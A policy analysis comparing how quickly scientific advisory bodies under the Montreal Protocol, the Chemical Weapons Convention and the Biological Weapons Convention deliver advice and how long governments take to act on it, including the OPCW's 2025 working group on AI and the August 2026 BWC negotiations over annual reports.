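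TEAP's task force had 22 members, nine of them from developing countries. It first tested whether leaks from old foam and equipment could explain the rise, but none of the wide range of leak rates it tried matched the measurements after 2012. The location did not match either, since about 70% of the foam made before 2006 was in Europe and North America, and the extra gas seemed to come from eastern Asia. The task force then reviewed the former uses of CFC-11 and judged that only new insulating foam was a likely explanation, partly because the usual substitute had become scarcer and more expensive. To account for the emissions, factories would have had to make 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2013 to 2017. This is several times the measured rise because most of the gas stays in the foam for years.

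The final report, TEAP (2019), came out in September 2019, ten months after the request. While the task force was working, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, using downwind stations in South Korea and Japan. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels*, they estimated the increase there at about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 40–60% of the global rise. Few regions have such stations downwind, so nobody could attribute the rest with confidence.

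The parties responded in November 2019, two months after TEAP's report. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3*, they asked any government that found it had exceeded its limits to explain why without delay, and encouraged all governments to look for illegal production and trade, without naming any country. They also asked TEAP for another report, and asked the scientific panel for ways to fill gaps in the monitoring network and to warn the parties earlier of preliminary signs.

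By then emissions were already falling. The scientific panel showed the same meeting early measurements that pointed to a drop, and its final report confirmed that global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, lower than in 2018. Emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019. The final report came late because the panel had waited for two new studies, and the World Meteorological Organization released it on 20 July 2021, according to NOAA's *WMO Releases Final Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021).

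| Question | Asked | Answered | Advice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely sources of the CFC-11 (TEAP) | November 2018 | September 2019 | 10 months |
| Size and origin of the CFC-11 emissions (scientific panel) | November 2018 | July 2021 | 32 months |
| Money needed for 2027–2029 (TEAP) | November 2025 | May 2026 | 6 months |
| HFC-23 emissions (TEAP) | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 months |

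TEAP took 10 months, half as long as the chemical weapons treaty's group on AI. It had an advantage because the parties did not have to create a new body first, and it already had a committee of foam specialists. But the request came six months after the *Nature* paper, so TEAP's final report came 16 months after the paper. That is longer than the 12-month average wait assumed earlier for a yearly report.

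The dates make it hard to credit the panels' advice with stopping the production. Public exposure is a more plausible explanation. Besides the *Nature* paper, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, claims that its investigations of China's foam industry exposed massive illegal use of CFC-11 there (EIA, 2021). But some producers may have started cutting back before any public exposure. Chipperfield and colleagues found that eastern China's emissions of two related chemicals, a raw material for CFC-11 and a common by-product, had already started to fall around 2016 and 2017.

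TEAP showed that leaks from old foam could not account for the extra CFC-11. Before that, a government could have blamed those leaks and done nothing. The scientific panel estimated that the extra emissions from 2012 to 2019 came to between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes, and that they would delay global ozone recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years and the closing of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years. How much new CFC-11 is now in foam and could later leak remains very uncertain.

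The parties did not need their power of adjustment here because the limit on CFC-11 was already zero. The case tested whether they could detect and respond to cheating, so it provides little evidence of how quickly they can write new rules.

### HFC-23 and the feedstock exemption

Other problems have lasted much longer under the same schedule. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 imply higher emissions than governments report. The parties asked about the gap in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the panels answered each time within about a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's lists of meeting documents and TEAP's 2026 volume. The gap remained in November 2026, when KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) was still reporting calls for better estimates and monitoring.

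The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material, or feedstock, for other products. Governments accepted the exemption because they thought that only about 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. A study in *Nature Communications* in April 2026, described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), put the losses at about 3.6% and found that feedstock use had grown by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At present rates, this could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, several times the global delay from the illegal CFC-11. The mistaken assumption persisted through many full assessments and yearly reports. When the parties discussed feedstocks in 2025, they postponed a decision.

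### What the BWC lacks

Four conditions helped the panels, and the BWC has few of them.

The gases controlled by the protocol can be measured in the air. CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so 17 stations were enough to estimate global emissions, whatever governments reported. A secret biological weapons programme releases nothing that can be measured this way. Download counts show roughly how often people have copied a biological AI model but not what they do with it, and people would notice a suspicious outbreak only after the harm had begun.

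The producers were also few enough to analyse. The task force examined 22 ways of making CFC-11 and worked out what equipment and raw materials each would need. Small workshops make at most 2,000 tonnes a year each, so at least 20 of them would have had to run at full capacity to supply even the lower estimate, and the task force doubted that they alone were responsible. In AI, a handful of companies make the most capable general models, and a panel could ask them questions. It would be harder to question the many small academic teams that release biological models, or the unknown holders of copied weights.

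Industry specialists did much of the technical work. In 2025 Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling equipment, and Midea, a Chinese appliance company, hosted the refrigeration committee. In 2024 the foam committee met at the European trade association for makers of foam ingredients. These links give the panels knowledge that no government has, but they also create a risk of bias. BWC members could recruit company scientists without changing the treaty, so this condition would be the easiest to copy if AI developers were willing to share what they know with 189 governments.

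Finally, the Protocol's parties can change its rules. The BWC has no adjustment procedure, and its ban doesn't need one because Article I already covers every new agent. But as AI improves, national measures such as export controls or checks on orders for synthetic DNA might need tightening, and BWC members can recommend these by consensus but cannot impose them. The Protocol's parties can also offer money and restrict trade. In 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of controlled chemicals, the first time they had used that power.

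People who work with the Protocol tend to explain its success by conditions like these. *Iran urges stronger global efforts to safeguard ozone layer* (Tehran Times, 2026) reports that Shina Ansari, head of Iran's environment department, credited science-based policymaking, wide participation, cooperation, commitment and dedicated funding. Megumi Seki, who heads the secretariat, has spoken of the institutional capacity that made the treaty effective. Neither was comparing review schedules, so their remarks are weak evidence. The cases are stronger evidence because the review calendar was the same for the quick response to CFC-11, the slow one to HFC-23 and the long failure on feedstocks, so it cannot explain the differences between them.

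Timing still mattered to some extent. The yearly decision-making meeting gave the CFC-11 inquiry its deadlines and let the parties respond two months after TEAP reported. If they had met only every other year, as they might under the secretariat's cheaper option, either the request of November 2018 or the response of November 2019 would have been delayed a year unless they had called an extra meeting. The BWC's yearly meeting has no agreed power to respond in this way.

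## The chemical weapons treaty: five-yearly reports and temporary working groups

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is closer in subject to the BWC than the Montreal Protocol is, and a permanent board of scientists has advised the OPCW since the 1990s. The board reports every five years and sometimes answers an urgent question in a few months. Its temporary working groups take a year or two. The OPCW dates and publishes most of this work, so it is possible to measure how long the advice took and, in some cases, how long governments then took to act on it.

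As with the BWC, governments don't need scientists to tell them whether the treaty bans a new substance. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General, who heads the organisation's staff, replied 16 days later that the treaty covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Scientific advice matters more for the treaty's three schedules, which list chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection, and for inspectors' methods.

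### The Scientific Advisory Board

The Director-General chooses the Scientific Advisory Board's 25 members from government nominees. They serve as individual experts, not as delegates. The board advises the Director-General, who sends its reports to governments with written comments, so each report gets an official response even if the treaty's members make no decision on it.

The Director-General has answered the Board's reports fairly quickly. The reply to the June 2021 report took 14 weeks (OPCW, *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Second Session*, 2021), and the reply to the May 2024 report took five (OPCW, *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Eighth Session*, 2024). The reply to the April 2025 report took between nine and ten weeks, and in it the Director-General wrote that emerging technologies such as AI needed "close and continuous examination" (OPCW, 2025).

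But the Board itself has been meeting less often. It met about every six months between its 32nd session in June 2021 and its 38th in May 2024. The 39th session followed in April 2025, and the OPCW scheduled the 40th for 5–8 May 2026. A finished draft can therefore wait months for the Board to approve it.

### AI in the reports of 2012, 2018 and 2023

The OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2023) notes that the Board's five-yearly reports go back to the first review conference. The last three, which the OPCW's AI group summarised in the introduction to its own report, show how a five-yearly cycle dealt with computing and AI.

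In October 2012 the Board noted that scientists were sharing more data and that databases of chemicals were growing, especially for chemicals that affect living things. Developers would later train chemical AI models on this kind of data, but the Board's remarks were not about AI.

The next report, in April 2018, had a section on big data, informatics and AI, after a workshop in Brazil the year before had discussed uses of AI. The Board recommended that it and the OPCW's staff keep assessing these fields. To do so, the Board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, more than four years later. The pandemic may explain part of the delay.

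In February 2023 the Board reported notable advances in AI and recommended that the OPCW "closely monitor the rapid development in AI-assisted chemistry" and consider the opportunities as well as the risks. The Director-General replied the same day that the spread of AI had been particularly striking. Nearly 17 months later, he announced a group to study it.

The Board noticed AI early, giving it a section of its own more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. It was slower to do anything specific about it. In both 2018 and 2023 it advised the OPCW to keep watching AI, but did not say who should report back or when.

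The 2023 report came out on 22 February, three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The next report in the series is for the 2028 conference, so a strictly five-yearly system would not have covered GPT-4 or anything after it until then. In practice, the Board's sessions and workshops filled some of the gap. The 2023 report was still useful because the Director-General, in his instructions for the AI group, cited its list of risks as grounds for setting up the group.

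### How the OPCW runs a temporary working group

The Board's rules allow the Director-General to create a temporary working group without a vote by the treaty's members. He appoints the chair, usually from the Board, and writes terms of reference that set the group's questions and time limit. The group's members come from the Board, universities, industry or scientific bodies, and it invites outside speakers. The Board must formally adopt the group's findings before they go to the Director-General for endorsement. When the group's time runs out, the Board and the Director-General decide whether it should continue.

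The temporary working groups depend on voluntary funding, as the AI group did. This makes it easy to start a group without a budget dispute, but a subject that no donor cares about might not get one.

Earlier groups studied the overlap between chemistry and biology, education and outreach, verification, investigative science, and biotoxins (poisons made by living things). They commonly ran for two years. The investigative science group, which looked at how to gather evidence about a suspected chemical attack, started in early 2018 and reported in December 2019. The biotoxin group also had about two years and reported in 2023.

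The group on chemical forensics, which studied how to trace a chemical to its source, started in January 2024 (OPCW, *Summary of the First Meeting*, 2024) and finished its mandate at the end of 2025. It was drafting its final report by its fifth meeting, in June 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General expected the report in April 2026, about 27 months after the group began.

Some of these groups led to lasting changes. The OPCW set up a permanent Advisory Board on Education and Outreach after the group on that subject. Action on biotoxins was slower. In October 2026, more than three years after the biotoxin group reported, the British government told the OPCW's Executive Council that it supported a draft decision to create a network of laboratories for analysing biotoxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW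 113th Executive Council*. It is unclear how much the group influenced the draft.

### The group on AI

In July 2024 Director-General Fernando Arias told the OPCW's Executive Council, the 41 governments that oversee the organisation between yearly conferences, that he would set up a temporary working group on AI. Its mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025, half the usual length.

The terms of reference covered six technical areas:

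- planning how to make a chemical, including retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the wanted molecule to its ingredients
- automated laboratories that people can operate from a distance
- the quality and protection of data
- predicting a chemical's properties
- combining readings from several sensors
- simulation and training

For each area, the group had to explain what people could now do that they couldn't before, what obstacles remained, and what outside factors might speed up or slow down adoption. It also had to advise on signs of misuse and on which AI tools were ready for the OPCW's own use.

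*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, lists 15 members, three from the Board and 12 outside experts. Most came from universities, and a few from companies and armed forces. One member, Michael Kuiper, was from Google DeepMind, and a colleague of his spoke at the first meeting. The slides list no one from OpenAI or Anthropic as a member or invited speaker. The group was therefore well placed to judge chemistry software but probably knew less about what the leading general models could do before their release.

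Invited experts gave half of the presentations the group heard. The full group met for only nine days in total, in April, June and September 2025, and members did much of the remaining work in four subgroups.

#### What the group found

The group concluded that AI was already changing the parts of chemistry that matter to the treaty. AI tools help chemists find workable ways to make a substance and predict how toxic it will be. The same tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design a poison. The group was also concerned about automated laboratories, which it described as still mostly confined to advanced research but becoming easier to buy and run remotely. If weapons work needs fewer skilled people on site, the signs that inspectors look for could change.

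The group made 16 recommendations: two on continued monitoring, four on outreach, three on verification, five on the OPCW's own readiness and training, and two on help for member states. Many are about using AI inside the OPCW, such as processing governments' declarations, training inspectors in simulated accidents, or running a secure chatbot for staff. Others deal with misuse. The group asked the OPCW's staff to keep an up-to-date list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially tools that require no identity check. It also wanted a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of questions on those platforms.

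Only one recommendation is addressed to governments, and it is also addressed to the OPCW's staff. Under it, they would pair countries that have advanced AI skills with countries still building them. With enough money, the staff could start on most of the other recommendations without a decision by the members. The BWC's office is too small to take on such a list.

The recommendations also seem likely to age slowly, because they hardly depend on any particular AI model. A list of vendors or a team of data scientists will be as useful after the next ten releases as it is now. The technical chapters will go out of date faster. The group used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help combine members' contributions into draft text. Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025, 11 days after the group's last full meeting, so it was newer than most of the evidence the group had heard.

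#### What it proposed instead of one big assessment

The group found that no single assessment, including its own, could suffice, but it didn't ask the Director-General to extend its mandate. Its first recommendation is for continued monitoring by staff, expert meetings or focus groups. Its second is for regular technical assessments of automated laboratories, along with exercises that test realistic uses.

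Neither recommendation gives an interval. The group also did not choose between the three methods or suggest a trigger for an early assessment, such as a jump in a model's test results. Leaving these decisions to the staff may have been sensible, as they know their budget better than 15 outside experts do. But the Board had asked for continued assessment in 2018 and close monitoring in 2023, and it took years for much to happen. A third request to keep watching could easily lead to the same delay.

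#### Where the 20 months went

Full meetings took up very little of the 20 months between the group's announcement and its report. The mandate began almost six months after the announcement. In the meantime, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states. The group's members met informally in January 2025 and held their first full meeting on 9–11 April, nine months after the announcement, according to OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025). The report came out two months after the mandate ended. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, a catalogue of papers on chemical and biological weapons, dates it to 3 March 2026.

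The OPCW could save several months, without shortening a group's working time, if it set money aside and kept a list of experts who had already agreed to serve. It could then begin a group within weeks. The AI group might have reported in about 15 months this way. A group with a narrower question might be able to report in ten months, the time TEAP took on CFC-11.

The OPCW published a summary of each meeting nine to 13 weeks after it ended. The first came out in June 2025, 11 months after the announcement. Governments and anyone else could read what the experts were hearing before the 20 months were up, but the recommendations came only at the end.

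The slow start may also have had benefits. The group had American, Chinese and European support at a time when those governments agreed on little else about AI. A faster group drawn from a few wealthy countries might have written much the same report but had more trouble getting it considered.

### What has happened since the report

On 10 March 2026, a week after the report's date, Arias told the Executive Council that the Board still had to formally adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. He had already put it on the OPCW's website so that governments could discuss it. The next Board session was two months away, so the Board's calendar accounted for part of the delay before the advice became official.

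At the same Council session, the European Union (2026) welcomed the report, called for experts to monitor AI "thoroughly and continuously", and offered more voluntary funding for work on new technologies. The Director-General's replies to earlier Board reports took five to 14 weeks, so one might have expected an answer by mid-August 2026. As of late November, the OPCW does not appear to have published an endorsement or a plan for carrying out the recommendations.

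In 2025, before the group finished, the OPCW's training and technology centre introduced an AI-supported platform that scans scientific papers, patents and news. It resembles the monitoring that the group proposed, but its purpose is to find equipment that the OPCW might test and use, so it could miss a new way to misuse an AI model.

A change of leadership and a shortage of money make a quick follow-up less likely. Arias left in July 2026, and his successor, Sabrina Dallafior, inherited the shortage. Members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, and she asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). TASS is Russia's state news agency, and Russia is in open conflict with much of the OPCW's membership, so the TASS account deserves some caution. But late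 payments were already a problem in 2025, when the OPCW had to draw €3 million from its reserve fund. Hiring AI specialists, as the group recommended, would be hard in those conditions.

In November 2026 the British government told the yearly conference that AI offered opportunities for peaceful chemistry but "could also change the nature and prevalence of the threat", according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. A month earlier it had pointed to the 2028 review conference as an occasion to update verification to reflect new technology. If members wait until then to make collective decisions on AI, their decision time will be at least 22 months, longer than the advice took.

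### Two quicker routes

#### A two-day meeting on AI

On 22 and 23 April 2024, Director-General Arias brought ten outside experts, two of them Board members, to the OPCW to discuss what AI could do and where it was heading. The AiXist Consortium (2025), a campaign group concerned with the risks of AI, lists IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture among the participants. The OPCW issued a note on the meeting on 23 May, and Arias announced the temporary working group less than seven weeks later.

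This was fast, but the meeting was meant to inform the staff rather than to give governments formal recommendations. It was also only one of the things that led to the group. At its own session in late May, the Board had advised bringing in AI experts, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024), and the German government held a conference on AI and weapons of mass destruction in June. The meeting does show that experts can outline a new field for a treaty body in two days, which is enough for the body to decide whether to look further.

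#### New nerve agents, 2018 to 2020

In March 2018, an attack in the English city of Salisbury injured a former Russian spy and his daughter, and led to the death that July of a woman with no connection to them. The attacker used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The treaty's schedules did not list any Novichok agents. That spring the Director-General asked the Board for advice on new types of nerve agents, and the Board delivered it in early July, two to three months after the request.

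The schedules took much longer to change. Under Article XV of the CWC, a government proposes a change, the Executive Council examines it, and the change goes through if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise the yearly conference decides. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the new agents in October 2018, and the Council recommended the change in January 2019. The proposal still went to the conference, which approved it in November 2019 together with a second set of additions that Russia had proposed. Members had never added chemicals to the schedules before. The additions took effect in June 2020, 180 days after the official notice.

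The Board's four months look less impressive if counted from when the problem first appeared. A Soviet chemist had written publicly about the Novichok programme long before the attack. The Board considered the agents in its report for the 2013 review conference, five years before the attack, but concluded that it lacked enough information to comment on whether they existed. The governments that knew more had not shared their information. More frequent reports would have reached the same conclusion unless one of those governments had changed its mind. Similarly, AI developers hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models.

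### Advice time and decision time

| Subject and route | Advice time | Decision time |
|---|---|---|
| AI, five-yearly report of 2023 | 58 months after the previous report | Same day for the Director-General's reply, nearly 17 months to the announcement of a group |
| AI, expert meeting of April 2024 | 1 month from the meeting to the written note | 7 weeks to the announcement of a group |
| New nerve agents, request of 2018 | 2 to 3 months from the request, 4 from the attack | 17 months to approval, 23 until the change took effect |
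| Chemical forensics, temporary group | About 27 months from the start of its mandate | No decision known |
| AI, temporary group | 20 months from the announcement, 14 from the start of its mandate | More than 8 months, no collective decision known |

The 2018 request is the only case in which members changed the treaty's own lists, and their decision took at least four times as long as the Board's advice. The governments that wanted the change spent three months preparing a proposal, and the others then took 13 months to approve it, so an immediate answer from the Board would hardly have brought the change sooner. The AI group's advice may take longer to produce than to act on, but only if the staff carry out the recommendations without waiting for the members.

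Much of the variation in how long the advice took comes from how broad the question was. The Board had to advise on one class of compounds and already had nerve-agent chemists. The AI group had to cover six technical areas, and the OPCW had to recruit most of its members from outside. Because somebody chose the short route for the narrow question, the table can't show that requests are inherently faster than groups. It suggests that a treaty body that wants advice within a few months should ask about one capability rather than AI in general, for example whether a new model makes a particular step in producing a poison much easier.

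These records give dates but almost no information about behaviour. No public evidence shows whether the AI report has led a software company to check its customers or a government to watch for the warning signs. The nerve-agent case is the only one where somebody could look for an effect, and it is discouraging. In August 2020, two months after the new listings took effect, Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok-type nerve agent, in a separate incident from his 2024 poisoning. Britain holds Russia responsible for the 2020 poisoning too. The listings may have deterred others or made it easier to gather evidence, but we can't determine that from the dates.

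BWC members are considering temporary groups in the draft they are negotiating. These groups could be slower to start than the CWC's, which begin when one official decides they should. The BWC has no such official, and if its members had to agree by consensus on every group's questions and experts, starting one would probably take longer than the six months the OPCW needed for its AI group.

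## The Biological Weapons Convention: the record and the 2026 dispute over annual reports

BWC members have met every year for most of the past decade, but they have not received a yearly scientific assessment. Since 2023 the Working Group has been designing a body that would write one. In August 2026 its delegates provisionally agreed that this body should report every year, after a dispute over who should receive the report. The choice of recipient affects whether members could respond together within months or only at the next review conference.

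### Yearly meetings without yearly advice

The Implementation Support Unit compiled the background paper for the 2022 review conference from members' submissions, so it covered only the topics they raised. If no government had mentioned protein-design software, for example, the paper would have left it out.

The expert meetings of 2018 to 2020 came closer to yearly review, with one each year on science and technology, but they produced no agreed advice. According to a United Nations record, the pandemic delayed the 2020 meetings, but the 2018 and 2019 meetings took place before it and also produced none.

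The frequency of meetings had little to do with this. Delegations presented papers and discussed them for a few days, but nobody had the job of reading the literature and drafting a judgement between meetings, when the Montreal Protocol's panels do most of their work. The factual reports could record that a delegation had raised a point but not whether it was right, and the consensus rule let one government block a finding without disputing the science.

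The yearly meetings have done even less since then, and those in 2023 and 2024 could not hold any substantive discussion, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

### The proposed advisory mechanism

The most detailed plan for a new system is in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair, Ambassador Meyer, submitted in October 2025. It includes a decision, ready for a conference to adopt, that would create a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism. The mechanism would advise members and have no power over policy. It would have two standing bodies, whose experts would serve as individuals and not as delegates:

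- The Review Group would be open to all members, and each government could name one expert.
- The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 experts. The review conference would appoint them from government nominees, with attention to their fields, regions and gender.

Under the October draft, the two bodies would work through the same cycle every year:

1. The review conference sets broad themes by consensus. The yearly Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them.
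2. The Review Group meets for four days, normally within 90 days of the yearly meeting, and writes a general review of the topics.
3. The Reporting Committee takes this review into account, meets twice for three days each time, and writes a report with findings and recommendations.
4. The next Meeting of States Parties receives both texts.

The mechanism would also prepare a broad study for each review conference of what new science meant for the treaty.

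This plan would fix the main fault of the 2018–2020 meetings by requiring named people to write something every year. Both bodies would still adopt their texts by consensus, but the texts would include minority views, so an expert who disagreed could record the disagreement and let the report go ahead. A determined objector could still hold up a report.

Time is a bigger constraint. The OPCW's group on AI had nine days of full meetings for one subject, while the Reporting Committee would have six days a year for all its subjects. AI might have to share that time with mirror biology, the effort to build molecules, and possibly organisms, that are mirror images of natural ones. At a side event in August 2026, listed in UNODA's programme, speakers were to discuss tracking mirror biology through a future review mechanism.

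The October draft is inconsistent about staff. One annex would add three posts to the Implementation Support Unit, bringing it to seven, to cover all its new duties, including a separate mechanism for international cooperation. Another would add three posts dedicated to science. If the total is seven, the same three posts cannot both be dedicated to science and cover all the new duties. The people who organise the scientists' meetings might then also be processing applications for laboratory training.

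#### Temporary groups in the October draft

The Reporting Committee could recommend a temporary working group of up to 15 people on a narrow question. The mechanism's chair would then put the proposal to all members under a written silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless a member objects by a deadline. The group would also need enough money. Once the group's chair had a list of experts, members would consider the names under a second silence procedure.

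So any of the 189 members could stop a group twice, while the OPCW's Director-General needs no such permission. Members are at least familiar with the procedure, which they used in May 2021 to deal with the postponed meetings. In August 2026, during talks on a fund for cooperation projects, some delegations complained that it lacked transparency, because members don't learn who objected or why.

#### Who could sit on the committee

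Under the October draft, the committee's members would come from research institutions, universities, the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. The list does not include AI companies, although a temporary group could invite experts from industry. The people who know most about unreleased models work for a few developers. Diplomats can already hear from some of them informally, and UNODA's programme for 20 August 2026 included a 45-minute briefing by speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

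If company scientists did join, governments would want to know about their interests. Delegates discussed this on 18 August 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Meyer asked what would happen to experts who lied in their declarations of interests, since nobody could punish them. Canada's delegate replied that such declarations are routine in science and aren't meant to punish anybody. Russia objected that governments could use accusations of bias to block other countries' experts. Poland pointed out that the OPCW's advisory board has a similar rule and said it had not seen a government abuse that rule. India suggested making declarations voluntary, but Panama thought that would undermine the mechanism. The delegates did not agree on a text that day.

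### What delegates changed in August 2026

The Working Group had agreed only about half of its draft report when its December 2025 session ended, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events reported that in February 2026 Russia called the discussion of the science text a "first reading", a description Meyer firmly rejected. Delegates had formally agreed 90.6% of the text by the morning of 18 August and 91.8% two days later. These figures measure the amount of text agreed, regardless of its importance.

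In Meyer's drafts, green text has been agreed in a formal session and yellow text only in informal talks. Uncoloured text is still open, and square brackets mark wording that somebody has proposed and others have not accepted. The Implementation Support Unit sent out the seventh revision, which includes all the August changes, on 27 August. The table compares the October 2025 draft with what delegates settled or left open in August, according to the session transcripts and Richard Guthrie's daily reports for the BioWeapons Prevention Project.

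| Part of the mechanism | October 2025 draft | August 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the yearly report | The Meeting of States Parties | "States Parties", with no meeting named |
| What the review conference receives | A broad study and a report on its topics | The yearly reports since the last conference, in one document |
| Who adds topics between conferences | The Meeting of States Parties | "States Parties" |
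| Who appoints the chair and vice-chairs | The Meeting of States Parties, or the review conference in its year | The Review Group, with two phrases still in brackets |
| Who fills a vacancy on the committee | The president of the review conference, after consulting members | Members, meeting informally, from a reserve list of up to ten |
| Formal meetings | Four days for the group, six for the committee | Much the same, in Geneva, plus online meetings of the committee |
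| Renewal | The next review conference decides | Agreed, except for the words "by consensus" |

The October draft gave the Meeting of States Parties three jobs that the August wording does not. The Meeting's role was so contentious that Meyer set the subject aside on the first day of the session, along with the question of where decisions need consensus. On the second day he also set aside economic sanctions and trade restrictions. The dispute extended even to how to replace a committee member who dropped out. Russia accepted the whole paragraph on this except the option of replacing the member at the yearly meeting, according to the United Nations transcript of 21 August.

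The two words still undecided in the renewal clause, which would require consensus, could matter more than anything else in the table. The advisory mechanism would end at each review conference unless members renewed it. If renewal required consensus, one government could end the mechanism after five years, and the mechanism's experts would know this as they wrote their reports. Without those words, members could perhaps renew it by a vote, though the conference has always worked by consensus and might continue to.

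### The argument of 18 August

The dispute over yearly reports took up part of the afternoon of 18 August. The UN's transcripts come from speech-recognition software and contain errors, such as a stray request in that morning's transcript to play a trailer for an Indian comedy show. They don't label speakers, so the names below depend on the order in which Meyer called on delegations and on what later speakers said about earlier ones.

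Guthrie's report of the day, published by CBW Events, also describes some delegations pressing for timely yearly reports to members and others wanting the review conference to consider any reports. But he wrote that nobody in the formal session had discussed sending reports through the Meeting of States Parties, whereas in the transcript the United States proposes it, and Russia, Cuba and Iran object. The transcript is probably right, because several other delegations then refer to the American amendment.

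The dispute began with a misunderstanding about paragraph 25 of the draft, which provided for a yearly report by the Reporting Committee and had the words "for consideration by the Review Conference" in brackets. Meyer asked whether delegates could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. Korea, France and Panama had thought he was removing the words too, but he removed only the brackets, which made the words agreed text. The British delegate apologised for not having reacted in time.

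Delegates then reached paragraph 26, under which the committee would write a consolidated report for the review conference in the year before it met. Russia asked to delete it. The conference would now receive the yearly reports under paragraph 25 anyway, and Russia saw no reason to burden the committee with another. The United States agreed that the paragraphs overlapped but proposed changing paragraph 26 so that the committee reported annually to the Meeting of States Parties. Of the twelve delegations that joined the debate, nine favoured yearly reporting to members in some form, while Russia, Cuba and Iran resisted the American wording. Decisions required consensus, so the majority could not settle the matter.

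#### Article XII

Russia argued that Article XII gives the consideration of scientific developments to the review conference, and that the article has not changed. But the article only requires the conference to take new science into account. It doesn't forbid members to consider the science sooner, and they held expert meetings on it in both 2018 and 2019 under the same article.

Russia has a better argument, which its delegate made more briefly. The powers of the yearly meeting are disputed, and a meeting that formally considers recommendations will come under pressure to adopt some of them. Members might then unintentionally give it new powers through a paragraph about reports. The American delegate answered that the text should say which meeting the committee reported to. Without a named recipient, no meeting has to put the report on its agenda and nobody has to reply. A compromise would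 have been to let the yearly meeting discuss the report but not adopt anything from it, though nobody seems to have proposed that in the formal session.

#### Five reports at once

The United Kingdom's delegate said that a mechanism that "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would seriously undermine the value of its advice. Germany said that the mechanism's purpose was basically to inform members more often. Singapore supported any wording that would give members yearly reports. Panama argued that members should not wait five years for news of scientific developments, since they would not wait that long to approve projects under the cooperation mechanism.

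These arguments are strong if members wouldn't see the reports until the conference. But under paragraph 25 the committee would have written a report every year in any case, and Korea read the paragraph's first sentence as already providing for a report to members. If members received each report when it was finished, a government could use it at once to change its own export controls or laboratory rules. Members would lose only the chance to act on it together. Panama's comparison is also limited, because the yearly decisions on projects are about spending money, while recommendations about science might ask governments to change their laws. Collective decisions matter most for measures that fail if some countries stay out, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which a buyer could avoid by ordering from a country that doesn't require them.

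#### A second look by the Review Group

Iran wanted to keep the consolidated report but send it to the Review Group, which would consider it and advise the conference "as appropriate". This would protect smaller countries, because every government could have an expert in the Review Group. The Reporting Committee has 25 seats, so at least 164 of the 189 governments would have no national on it.

Germany objected that the Review Group meets early in the cycle and the committee later, so the group might have no chance to consider the committee's report before the conference began. Members could fix this with an extra meeting, but they would have to pay for it. The October draft already allowed the group to speak first, and it required both bodies to record minority views, which addresses part of Iran's concern.

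#### Yearly reports and a consolidated report

Niger's delegate saw merit in both paragraphs. Under Niger's approach, members would get a report every year, and the committee would write a consolidated one in the year before the conference. This was closest to what the Montreal Protocol's panels do, and it would have kept the main advantage of a long cycle, the chance to weigh several years of evidence together. It would also have given the committee more work, as Russia had warned.

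Spain and Panama then asked Meyer to put the brackets back around the disputed words. Russia replied that Meyer had promised not to reopen green text, and that if he did, it would withdraw its agreement to the paragraph. Meyer remarked that they had lost half an hour for nothing, and moved on.

### The compromise of 19 August

Meyer then divided the open issues among small closed groups, and Pakistan led the one on science. Several groups met at the same time, and some delegations have only one person in the room, so many could not attend. That afternoon Pakistan's delegate presented new wording for two paragraphs to the full session, according to the United Nations transcript of 19 August. He said the yearly reports should not pile up in "cold storage". The Reporting Committee would write a report each year and send it to States Parties. In the year of a review conference, the Implementation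 Support Unit would combine all the yearly reports since the last conference into a single document and pass it on. Delegates agreed to both paragraphs within minutes.

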